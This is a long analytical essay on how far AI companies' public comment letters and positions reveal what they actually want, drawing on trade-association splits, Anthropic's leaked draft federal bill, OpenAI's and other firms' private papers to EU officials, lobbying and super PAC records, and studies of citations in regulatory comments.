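Companies rarely disagree openly with their trade associations, because they can usually get a sentence removed from a draft before anyone outside sees it. In the clearest case involving AI, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had broken with ITI over bills to restrict exports to China. One, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to track their AI chips to make smuggling harder. Another, the MATCH Act, would press American allies to limit sales of chip-making equipment to China.

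Flynn opposed the tracking requirement in his June testimony, arguing that foreign customers would see it as a sign of American government control over the technology. ITI did want allies to adopt matching controls on equipment, but it preferred to leave the details to the Commerce Department's export bureau rather than fix them in a statute. Its members include Nvidia, which sells the chips. Anthropic buys computing power, fears Chinese competition and has long argued for stricter export controls, so a compromise between the two companies would have been difficult.

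The dispute is good evidence of what Anthropic wants, because the company disagreed publicly when it could have stayed quiet behind a shared position. It is weaker evidence of what the other members want. OpenAI also asked in June for stronger export controls and for loopholes to be closed, yet it had no comparable public break with ITI. OpenAI may not have supported these particular bills, or may have thought the subject not worth a public dispute.

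Companies usually dissent more quietly, by publishing their own proposals without addressing the association's letter, as OpenAI did in July. OpenAI went further in September, when it wrote that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". It did not criticise BSA, ITI or TechNet, all of which had asked that spring for guidance on AI agents to be voluntary. The two positions are compatible, since the associations were discussing NIST guidance for every kind of company, while OpenAI was discussing a law for frontier developers. But someone who read only the associations' letters would not learn that OpenAI wanted the law.

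### What climate lobbying adds

Researchers have been comparing companies' positions with those of their trade associations longer on climate policy than on any other issue. InfluenceMap, the think tank whose scoring method was described earlier, studied about 100 of the world's largest industrial companies in 2015. It reported that nearly half were obstructing climate legislation themselves, while almost all of the companies studied belonged to associations that did so. The gap suggests that companies with moderate public positions were funding opposition through their associations.

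That comparison exaggerates the gap because large companies join many associations. If a company belongs to ten and each has a one-in-four chance of being obstructive, the probability that at least one is obstructive is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, even if the company ignored climate when choosing them. A fairer measure would weight each membership by the company's dues or its seat on the board. InfluenceMap now scores a company's own lobbying separately from that of its associations before combining the two, which at least lets readers see the difference.

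Some companies have compared their own positions with those of their trade associations. In its *Industry Associations Climate Review* (2019), the oil company Shell examined 19 associations and found some disagreement with nine. It left a tenth, the American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, because the differences were too great. Shell chose the associations and decided which differences mattered, so the review was not independent. But outsiders could learn from it where Shell disagreed with its associations, which they can rarely learn from a comment letter. A frontier AI developer could publish a similar review of its associations' positions on audits and incident reports.

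When members leave, an association doesn't necessarily change its position. In 2009 Apple and the energy companies PG&E, Exelon and PNM Resources left the US Chamber of Commerce over its climate policy, and Nike resigned from its board but remained a member. The Chamber still went to court the next year to challenge the federal finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. Departures can even make an association's position firmer, because the members most likely to argue for moderation no longer help decide it.

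### Non-profits and their corporate donors

Companies also speak indirectly, through groups that nobody would list under industry. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) matched comments on US federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with grants from companies' charitable foundations to non-profits, to examine whether the non-profits' comments were as independent as an agency would assume.

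"Hall of Mirrors: Corporate Philanthropy and Strategic Advocacy" found that shortly after a company's foundation gave money to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Comments from recent recipients were also closer in wording to the donor's comment than those from other non-profits on the same rule. When recipients had commented too, the agency's discussion of its final rule was closer to the company's comment.

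The results don't prove that companies bought opinions, because a foundation may give to groups that already agree with it, and the money may just pay for staff who have time to write. Either way, the agency would have a problem, because it would receive more letters on the company's side than it otherwise would, and some would seem to come from disinterested outsiders. The similarity to the final rule is the weakest evidence, because companies and their grantees may both comment more where they expect the agency to agree.

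The data end before the first large AI consultation, so they don't show whether the same thing happened in the AI dockets. The finding still affects how to read those dockets, because neither NTIA's count of advocacy groups nor the civil society label that Carvão and colleagues used records who funds the groups. A reader would need to know that before treating the groups' letters as a check on industry, and the information is only partly available. American corporate foundations must list their grants in public tax filings, which is how Bertrand and colleagues could trace them, but a company that gives money directly generally doesn't have to disclose it.

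## Do firms want what their letters say?

A company that writes its own letter doesn't have to satisfy the other members of an association, so its letter should be closer to what it wants. But the company still decides what to tell the government, knowing that rivals, journalists and its own staff may read it. Since 2023, leaks and freedom-of-information requests have revealed several private papers that AI companies gave to lawmakers and officials. Few flatly contradict the companies' public positions. More often, a company publicly supports a duty in general terms but privately asks for a narrower one when the wording of a law is at stake.

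### Four meanings of "position"

Suppose Congress is considering a law requiring yearly independent audits of AI developers. One developer would prefer no audit law, but it expects one to pass and thinks it can get a version that lets developers choose their auditors. It publishes a letter welcoming independent audits, while its lobbyists ask for a later start date. A journalist could accurately describe the company as against audits (what it wants), for weak audits (what it thinks it can get), for audits (what it says in public) or for delay (what it does).

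Economists often trust what people choose over what they say they prefer. Someone who buys apples when pears cost the same presumably likes apples more. This inference works less well for lobbying, because a company can't simply choose the law it wants. It responds to what legislators seem likely to pass, so a change in its behaviour may only mean its options changed.

Political scientists disagree about whether some large employers' support for the US Social Security Act of 1935 showed what they wanted. In *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002), Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued that such support is poor evidence of employers' wishes, because by then the Depression had made some such law very likely. Peter Swenson, in *Capitalists against Markets* (2002), gave more weight to the employers' own interests, since a national scheme could impose costs on competitors that offered their workers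 less.

The AI industry's options changed in a similar way in June 2026, when the government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at frontier developers told Politico this improvised approach did more damage than anything the Biden administration had proposed. The industry had donated heavily to elect President Trump on the promise that he would leave AI alone. The executives may have disliked formal rules as much as ever but preferred them to unpredictable orders.

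Masnick (2026), an opinion writer at Techdirt, wrote that venture capitalists who had warned that Biden would shut down powerful models cheered when Trump's officials did so. If he is right, their earlier objection was partly about which administration held that power.

### Why a letter may differ from the rest

A company writes for a particular audience. OpenAI proposed licences to the Commerce Department in 2023 and a voluntary partnership to a deregulating White House in 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that when Anthropic published its framework for federal law in June 2026, it was fighting the Pentagon in court and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic therefore had reasons to look responsible to some readers and easy to work with to others.

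Knowingly lying to a federal agency about a material fact is a crime, so a company's description of its own testing deserves some trust. The law is a weaker check on the company's opinion about which rules would be best, because an opinion can hardly be proved false. A company's lawyers also have a reason to take out admissions. If a letter says that the company's model could help someone make a weapon, a victim's lawyer may later quote it to show that the company knew of the danger. A letter may therefore understate the danger that the company sees.

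A company that wants to seem reasonable may welcome a duty it dislikes, particularly if it expects a mild version to prevent a strict one. A company that is bargaining may instead overstate its objections so that it has something to concede. The ten associations that called the EU's planned duties on general-purpose AI "virtually impossible" in 2022 may have been bargaining in this way.

Contradicting its letters in private still hurts a company, because officials trust its next letter less and opponents quote the old one. When Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October 2026, critics could compare it with the framework the company had published in June, and Anthropic promised within days to rewrite part of the bill. A company that had never published a detailed position would have been much harder to embarrass.

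How much a reader should learn from a letter depends on how often a company with different wishes would write the same thing. In odds, the rule is:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the act if the company wants the law ÷ chance of the act if it doesn't)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 50% chance a company wants an audit law. A company that wants one would publish a supportive letter 80% of the time, while a company that doesn't would do so 40% of the time, because it expects a law anyway and would like some credit. A supportive letter therefore doubles the odds that the company wants the law, which raises the probability from 50% to 67%.

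Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company wants an audit law, and the company then registers its support for a particular audit bill that its rivals are fighting. If half of the companies that want the law would do that, but only 5% of those that don't, the odds that this company wants it rise tenfold, and the probability goes to 91%. An act is better evidence of what a company wants when it would harm an insincere company's interests.

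### What text analysis can measure

Political scientists have built statistical methods for estimating a group's position from the words it uses. One of the best known is Wordfish, which Jonathan Slapin and Sven-Oliver Proksch published in 2008. It assumes that the expected number of times word *j* appears in document *i* is

exp(α*ᵢ* + ψ*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ*θ*ᵢ*)

where α allows for the length of the document, ψ for how common the word is, θ is the document's position on a scale, and β measures how strongly the use of the word changes along that scale. If "burden" has a β of 1, a letter one point further along the scale should contain the word about 2.7 times as often as another letter of the same length. The computer sees only the word counts and finds the positions that fit them best.

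Heike Klüver applied the method in 2009 to an EU consultation on carbon emissions from cars and found that its scores agreed well with hand coding. Adriana Bunea and Raimondas Ibenskas objected in 2015 that consultation papers differ in length, style and subject, and that the method can mistake those differences for differences in position. The objection applies strongly to the AI dockets, where one company may write about electricity and another about biological weapons. The method would place the two far apart even if they agreed on every safety rule.

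*Polarized Pluralism* (2020), by Jesse Crosson, Alexander Furnas and Geoffrey Lorenz, uses recorded positions on bills to place more than 2,600 interest groups on the same scale as members of Congress. This avoids the problem of vocabulary, and a position on a bill commits a group to more than a general letter does. But all of these methods measure public positions. Even a perfectly accurate score for a letter would not show whether the company meant it, so testing that requires other records.

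### Anthropic's confidential draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic's representatives had shown to lawmakers in confidence. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document with a header on every page marking it as a privileged discussion draft, last edited on 29 September. The document does not name Anthropic, but a spokesperson confirmed the draft. The text was unfinished, with an empty findings section, three candidate titles, and many penalties and time limits in brackets or blank.

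The table compares the draft with the framework that Anthropic had published in June.

| Subject | Public framework, June | Confidential draft, September | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model covered | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations | Yes |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with published standards and possibly licences | Required every 180 days, with no standards or licences | Partly |
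| Who can stop a model | Several options, including an agency acting alone or through a court | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | The draft picks one option |
| Grounds for stopping it | Four violations, one of them a significant risk of catastrophe | A foreseeable, imminent risk of mass harm | The draft is narrower |
| State laws | Override them only if federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Override rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, and state powers to suspend a model | Mostly no |

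Under Anthropic's draft, the court could first suspend a model for 45 days. The provisional order in the FRONTIER Act would also last 45 days, but the Commerce Secretary could issue it without asking a court. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court in Anthropic's draft would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public.

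The damage thresholds were more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. California's SB 53 uses the same numbers, and Anthropic's framework had recommended a definition in line with that law. The draft added a requirement that the risk be imminent. Suppose an evaluator found a 2% chance that a model would help someone release a dangerous virus within a year. Under the framework, an agency might call that a significant risk and stop further releases until the company improved its safeguards. Under the draft, government lawyers would have to persuade a judge that a 2% chance over a year is an imminent risk.

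The framework would also have allowed an agency to act when a company had not completed its safety documents or had hired an unqualified evaluator. According to Politico, the government could block a model under the draft only for imminent danger. So a company that gave its evaluator too little access might be fined, but its model would stay on sale.

The gap was wider on state law. In June, Anthropic wrote that any override should be narrow and should not displace state law outside the federal functions that Congress had chosen. The draft followed this in part by leaving alone laws on child safety, privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. But it also barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act does not do. After its own models went offline in June, Anthropic had already suggested that the power to block models should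 be federal, although its head of state policy called this an evolving conversation. The framework does not include that suggestion.

Safety advocates strongly criticized the draft. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators who need no licence would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the judge would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. Hashim added that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for a safe model, so the rules would stay fixed while the technology changed. But he said the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

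Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote the company's reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino described the draft as a translation of the framework for a few congressional offices that wanted to see it as a bill, and said the draft left out some of what the company would like in law. He promised new wording on preemption to match the framework, with a clearer role for states in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's capacity to shut a model down. The existing wording was "not precise enough", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

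He promised less on the other complaints. He defended a meaningful standard of proof in court because a power to halt models could be abused, but agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody could use the power. He thought it was probably time to revisit the damage thresholds. He also wrote that the draft would not replace the government's export controls or its other national security powers. Stanciuc reports that the draft would ban any other agency or official from suspending a model, so it could leave those powers intact only if the ban has an exception.

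Imprecise drafting could plausibly explain the preemption clause, because Anthropic had published more careful language three months earlier and had no obvious reason to abandon it in a text that could leak. It is a poor explanation for the draft's instructions to the court, since somebody had to decide that the judge should owe no deference to Commerce and should weigh the developer's losses. Cimino compared the procedure with emergency action on dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz answered that workplace safety law lets the government get a restraining order without notifying the employer, so the comparison supports a faster procedure than the draft's.

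Anthropic also described the draft differently as criticism grew. On 16 October, its spokesperson told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework" and contained policies that Congress should act on, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A few days later, Cimino called it a translation that needed work. On 7 December, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that it fell short of a formal bill and that he had not read it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He said his team had gone too far by producing a complete document, that the preemption language was too broad, and that the company's position had not changed.

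The first description is probably the best guide to how Anthropic presented the draft to Congress, because the company gave it before the backlash. The blanks in the text do support Amodei's claim that the draft was far from final. His admission also makes it harder to say what a firm wants, because no single person or group is the firm. Anthropic's lawyers wrote a bill that its chief executive had not read, based on a framework that other staff presumably helped to write.

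The draft is most revealing about how Anthropic would choose among its own options. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* announced the framework as including government authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". The framework itself listed possible approaches to that authority, and the draft provided for a court order with a high standard of proof. Each later text is compatible with the one before it but gives the government less power than a reader of the earlier text would have expected.

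Hashim attributed this to business interests and the company's experience in June. Cimino's explanation was that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any safety law that did not also limit regulation. If he is right, the draft shows what Anthropic thought Congress would pass. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a cautious bill would both serve the company's business interests and be easier to pass.

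### OpenAI's paper to Brussels

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper on the draft AI Act. TIME obtained it through freedom-of-information requests and reported on it in June 2023. OpenAI had argued that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. It also objected to an amendment that would have classified systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. OpenAI thought existing requirements to label such material were enough.

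The article attracted attention because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spent the previous weeks calling for regulation, including licences for powerful models. He had also said on a tour of Europe that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not, a threat he soon withdrew.

OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for the paper, that it described how the company released systems such as GPT-3 safely, and that the Act had changed a great deal since. It said it still supported the EU's aim of making AI tools safe.

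The paper and the public statements can both be sincere. In the paper, OpenAI opposed duties on the model it was selling, while in Washington it proposed licences for future models much more capable than any then on the market. Its June 2023 letter to the Commerce Department even exempted GPT-4. A reader of both documents would conclude that OpenAI wanted strict rules later and light ones now. That view is coherent, but it was also very convenient for OpenAI, whose existing products would escape the strict rules. OpenAI's later retreat from licences is some evidence that it was not sincere, although it accepted mandatory tests in 2026.

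The paper also shows how little the public record covered. Several of the disputed rules came from amendments on which the Commission had not opened a consultation, so no docket would have contained OpenAI's objections.

### What Google, Microsoft and Meta sent to governments

The largest set of private papers comes from the end of the negotiations over the same law, in the second half of 2023, when the Parliament, the Council and the Commission met behind closed doors to agree on a final text. Companies had sent the papers to member states, and Corporate Europe Observatory obtained them through freedom-of-information requests to the Swedish government. It published them in full with its report, *Byte by byte*. The group campaigns against corporate influence on the EU and wants limits on large technology companies' access to lawmakers, like those on tobacco companies. The papers are good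 evidence, but the group's account of their effect needs more caution.

Google wrote in early September that the Act should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only "when they are deployed for high-risk uses". In October, it asked negotiators to reject a special tier of duties they were considering for the most capable models. It compared the idea to regulating how a factory builds a car instead of crash-testing the result. This fits well with Google's public preference for existing laws and regulators.

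Microsoft's papers fit its public statements less well. In May 2023, the company published its proposal for licensing highly capable models, which included outside testing. In its papers to EU governments, it asked them to remove references to independent experts from the duties on foundation models and to exempt models that a company had not put on the market. Minutes of a March 2023 meeting with the Commission record the company asking for rules based on the risk of applications "and not on the technology", although a licence for a powerful model is a rule on the technology.

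Microsoft's American and European positions moved closer in October, when it asked that duties apply only to the most capable models, the group it had wanted licensed in America. But its request about independent experts is hard to reconcile with the licensing plan. The simplest explanation is that the American plan was only an idea, while the European text was about to become law. Companies seem more willing to accept duties that nobody has drafted yet. OpenAI's record over the same two years fits this pattern.

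Meta sent governments a 134-page table that set out the three institutions' texts side by side, with a fourth column for its own wording and reasons. Few advocacy groups could produce such a table. It shows Meta's objections much more fully than the company's public comments do, but the two are consistent, since Meta has also opposed most binding duties in public.

All three companies objected to disclosing the copyrighted material in their training data. Google called the requirement "unnecessary and difficult to implement", and Microsoft called it disproportionate. They also resisted reporting on the environmental effects of their models. Google and Microsoft wanted the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI to cover only images, sound and video, or only deepfakes, which would have left out chatbot text.

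Corporate Europe Observatory argued that Microsoft must have had inside knowledge of the plan for tiers, because Microsoft's updated paper is dated 13 October, four days before the press reported the plan. That is likely, though four days is a short lead and many officials in 27 governments knew about the plan. The group also thought lobbying had left the Act with "no teeth". It wrote this before the talks ended and was partly wrong, because the final Act imposes duties on general-purpose models, including a public summary of training data.

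### Lobbying disclosures and meetings

Public lobbying registers offer a way to check companies' letters without relying on leaks. Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act, companies report each quarter how much they spent on lobbying, which bills and subjects they lobbied on, and which federal bodies they contacted. They don't have to say whether they supported or opposed a bill. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. The increase shows that Washington became more important to the company, but not what its lobbyists asked for. The filings also leave out state lobbying, including lobbying on California's SB 1047.

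Meeting records have the same limit. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament declared for 2023 up to mid-October, and 185 of them, or two thirds, were with companies and trade associations. The most meetings, 67, took place in March, when two leading members proposed treating systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Among senior Commission officials, 84 of 97 meetings were with industry. These figures show when companies cared and how easily they got in, but not what they wanted. Learning that requires the minutes, and members of the Parliament, unlike the Commission, do not have to answer freedom-of-information requests.

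A company's conduct outside lobbying can be more revealing than its letters. Amazon has written little about safety duties, yet Masnick writes that it tipped off the government about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's new models in June 2026, shortly before officials restricted them. Amazon had money to lose as one of Anthropic's largest investors, but it also sells competing models. Masnick's account suggests that Amazon takes some security risks seriously, but it doesn't show which laws the company would support.

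### Super PACs

Campaign spending shows which side a spender favors better than lobbying reports do, because it supports some candidates and opposes others. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It must disclose its donors, but a donor can be a non-profit that does not disclose who funds it.

The largest AI group, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It favours a single national AI policy over differing state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

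Andreessen Horowitz's political spending is consistent with its letters, since venture capital investors were the group most in favour of speed and deregulation in their comments on the AI Action Plan. OpenAI's position is harder to judge. In December 2025, the company welcomed the amended RAISE Act, a month after a group backed by its president, Greg Brockman, had announced a campaign against the law's sponsor. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation isn't a corporate position, but a senior executive's multimillion-dollar gift is reasonable evidence of what some of the company's leaders want.

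Meta created its own super PACs in 2025, including one for state elections in California. That matches its letters, in which it has accepted fewer legal duties than any other large developer. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who support AI safeguards. Former congressman Brad Carson, one of the group's leaders, also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has commented on several of the bills described above. The connection is relevant, although Americans for Responsible Innovation has also criticised the kind of compromise on state law that Anthropic prefers.

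Donations are also imperfect evidence of what a company wants. A company that gives $20 million to one side of a fight may be trying to hurt competitors as well as support a principle, and a committee's advertisements may be about immigration or prices and never mention AI. Donations are still harder to fake than letters, because a company that secretly opposed safety laws would be unlikely to spend $20 million electing people who want them.

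### Conduct that matched the letters

Anthropic has also put effort into state bills. After endorsing California's SB 53, it backed a stricter bill in Massachusetts in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI wrote to Massachusetts legislators objecting to the bill's AI provisions and suggesting a requirement like one in an Illinois bill.

Both companies acted in line with what they had published. Anthropic wanted states to stay free to legislate until Congress passes a strong law, and OpenAI wanted state laws to be alike.

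Amodei described his own part in such work in his December post, which the Chinese news site Phoenix summarises in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He was replying to Bullock, who had written that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about legislation but that the company now had to be judged by its actions. Amodei wrote that in 2024 he thought SB 1047 was almost certain to be vetoed unless a large developer was at least neutral. He said he drafted several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor, wrote most of the letter asking for amendments, and called the governor to repeat the company's position.

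He also wrote that Anthropic had pushed for laws stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and had played a key part in a strong law in Illinois. Legislators in those states could confirm or deny this, so making it up would be riskier than making an insincere statement of principle.

His account of 2024 suggests that the long list of objections in Anthropic's July letter was meant to rescue the bill. A company trying to kill it probably would not have had its chief executive rewrite it. But the account is one participant's memory, written in response to criticism. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) described the company's August letter as support with reservations. Amodei did not ask the governor in that letter to sign the bill, and outsiders don't know whether he went further by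 phone.

EconoTimes reported that some social media users drew the opposite lesson from the post, suspecting Anthropic of promoting rules that would hold back open-source competitors. The money and effort a company puts into supporting a law can show that it wants the law but rarely show why, because its conduct would look the same whether it wanted to reduce danger, burden rivals, or both.

### What letters show well and badly

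The list runs from what a company's letters show best to what they show worst.

1. What the company will let others hold it to. Anthropic's critics could measure its draft bill against its published framework, and the company accepted that standard when it promised to rewrite the preemption clause.
2. Facts about its own practices, since lying to a federal agency is a crime. The company can still choose which facts to include.
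3. The clauses it wants changed. Precise amendments take work, and a company seldom bothers to rewrite a clause that it doesn't care about.
4. Opposition to a pending rule. Few companies pretend to dislike a safety rule, but many exaggerate how much harm it would do.
5. Support for a pending bill. This is good evidence if competitors are fighting the bill, and much weaker if it is about to pass anyway.
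6. Support for a duty that nobody has drafted. OpenAI and Microsoft both endorsed licences in 2023, and neither was asking for them two years later.
7. Which of several options it would choose. Anthropic's framework contained a range of ways to stop a dangerous model, and only the leaked draft showed which one it would put in front of Congress.
8. How hard it will push. A letter costs a few days of staff time, whereas donations, meetings and a chief executive's own hours are scarce.
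9. What it would want if it could write the law alone. Even a confidential draft reflects a guess about what legislators will pass, and people inside the company may disagree about the answer.

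## Do the letters contain evidence, and do agencies act on them?

A company has more reason to write a careful letter if officials use it. Otherwise, the letter is mostly a public statement, and the company can save its best arguments for private meetings. Researchers have studied both the evidence commenters offer and whether rules change afterwards. For AI, there is good data only on the evidence, because federal agencies have finished so few AI rules.

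### What the letters cite

Tran and colleagues studied the sources that commenters cited in their letters to regulators. They collected comments from 40 federal AI dockets and analysed the 2,664 that remained after removing short comments and duplicates. Their statistical models include comments from only 26 dockets, presumably because the other 14 had none left after these cuts.

The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find each sentence that cited a source, along with its link, footnote or reference. To check the model, they marked the citations in 101 comments by hand. About 82% of the sentences the model picked did cite a source, and it found about 90% of the ones the researchers had marked. Errors of that size could not create a twofold gap between groups unless the model was much less accurate on one group's letters.

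The final set contained 26,540 citations. About 54% were to websites, 20% to research articles, 19% to government documents and 6% to legal sources. Longer comments cite more, so the researchers compared groups at equal comment length. They also adjusted for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented several times.

| Type of commenter | Citations compared with a business | Expected citations in a comment of typical length |
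|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 times | 2.5 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Trade association | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 times | 9.6 |

The differences among the last four groups could easily be due to chance, but all four clearly cited more than businesses did. Compared with businesses, trade associations cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate, government documents at 2.3 times the rate, and research articles at about the same rate. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which companies rely on informal sources and their associations make the legal case. The figures fit that idea, but they would look the same if associations employed more lawyers.

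Preprints, research papers that have not yet passed peer review, made up 42% of the research citations. No group cited them at a reliably higher rate than the others.

Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 56% cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 commenters made 55% of all the self-citations (2,093 of 3,817). Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations, so self-citation was concentrated in particular organisations more than in industry.

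Tran and colleagues found that about 16% of the research works businesses cited were their own, compared with 40% for universities. This contradicts the statement in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. Businesses do stand out in how much of their self-cited research consisted of preprints, at 64% compared with 38% for universities. An official reading those letters could less often rely on peer reviewers to have checked the work.

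### What a citation count misses

The number of citations in a letter is a weak measure of the quality of its evidence. A company may cite nothing but describe in detail how its own safeguards failed, which is information no university could provide. Another letter may have 40 footnotes but cite only studies that support its writer. The researchers did not examine why commenters cited their sources, and their "website" category includes both technical reports and company blog posts.

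They also discarded every attachment after the first in each submission, because they wanted only the evidence that commenters cited themselves. If a company attached its own test report to a short letter, the report would not be counted.

The study does not record whether commenters support or oppose a rule, so it can't show whether supporters of an audit law cite better evidence than opponents. It also puts all businesses in one group. Frontier developers are a small part of that group and may cite much more research than the average company.

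Tran and colleagues nevertheless use citations to sort commenters into "issue advocates", who narrow an official's choices, and "honest brokers", who widen them, a distinction they take from the political scientist Roger Pielke. They see businesses as advocates and civil society groups as brokers because the civil society groups cited every kind of source more often. But an advocacy group can cite every kind of source to support a single demand, so the number and variety of its citations don't make it a broker.

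The study is more useful as a test of "information capture", the worry that regulated companies overwhelm an agency with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in the comments alone, since businesses supplied less of every kind of source than universities and civil society groups did. They also point out that low citation rates are at odds with industry's calls for evidence-based policy. The criticism is fair for any company that wants rules to wait for evidence but supplies none, though the study does not identify those companies.

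### Do comments change rules?

In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulators, cited by Tran and colleagues, respondents said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Researchers who have applied the stricter test of comparing proposed rules with final ones disagree about how much comments matter.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined over 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business commenters influenced the content of final rules, and that their influence grew as their share of the comments rose. *Comments that Count*, a study of corporate governance rules at the Securities and Exchange Commission, similarly found that the commission was more likely to cite letters from listed companies in its final rules, and that those letters were more likely to lead to material changes.

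Other researchers have found that agencies seldom make large changes after publishing a proposal. In *When Will They Listen?*, Stuart Shapiro found that agencies writing rules with a large economic impact made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They made a change more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer wording, but much less often when the request was substantive. They answered legal objections at length but rarely changed policy because of them.

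Agencies have a reason to answer comments at length even when they leave a rule unchanged, because a court may strike down the rule if the agency ignored a serious comment. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), as Tran and colleagues summarise it, covers 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. A citation to a company's letter in a final rule therefore doesn't show that the letter persuaded the agency.

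The remaining third of citations did come with a change, but the agency may have made it for another reason. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, show how common this could be. They divided EPA proposals into obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and used a language model to match comments to each one. This is similar to coding AI letters by obligation, except that they could also see whether each obligation remained in the final rule.

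The main results cover 12,243 obligations. The EPA revised 69% of those that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the rest. Much of that gap may reflect differences between rules rather than the influence of comments, since a contested rule may attract more comments and also need more rewriting. Within a single rule, the odds of revision were about 1.5 times as high for the heavily discussed obligations, but the statistical range of 0.83 to 2.87 includes 1, so there may be no effect. The EPA made most of its revisions to obligations that no commenter had mentioned.

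Opposition didn't seem to make the EPA more likely to revise an obligation than support did. The agency revised 62% of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68% of those that at least one supported, a difference that could be due to chance.

Fan and Yao also found that organisations made up most of the commenters on 87% of the heavily discussed obligations that the EPA merely reworded, but on only 57% of those it changed in substance. They had to guess from comment titles which commenters were organisations, and a stricter rule for identifying them halved their share of the data. The finding covers nonprofits as well as companies, so it doesn't contradict the research on business influence.

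Researchers can't apply the same test to the main federal proposals on frontier AI, the Commerce Department's rules for cloud providers and developers. The department did not finalize either, so there is no final text to compare with what the companies asked for.

### Influence before there is a proposal

Most of the AI dockets come from requests for information, so companies commented before there was any proposal. *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019) reviews research on whether lobbying matters more at this stage. Some scholars think it does, because an agency has usually made its main choices by the time it publishes a proposal.

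Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues tested whether agencies act on comments, using 36 Department of Transportation rules and almost 500 comments. Each rule had begun with an advance notice, which works much like a request for information. They found signs that early commenters shaped the proposals and sometimes stopped an agency from pursuing a rule the commenters didn't want. Private conversations with officials, which are common at this stage, seemed to have both effects too.

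When early lobbying works by preventing a rule, it leaves almost no evidence. If an agency receives 50 business letters against mandatory audits and then proposes nothing, the letters may have persuaded it, or it may never have planned a rule. The federal record on AI fits both explanations, and also a third, the change of administration in January 2025.

Lobbying can also change a rule after the comment period closes. The White House reviews significant rules before agencies issue them. Between 2005 and 2011, the text of rules that interest groups lobbied on during this final review changed by an average of 18%. Yackee's literature review also covers studies that found more change when business dominated the lobbying. Yackee cautions that such findings don't prove that business has captured the agencies, partly because companies often bring specialised knowledge that officials need.

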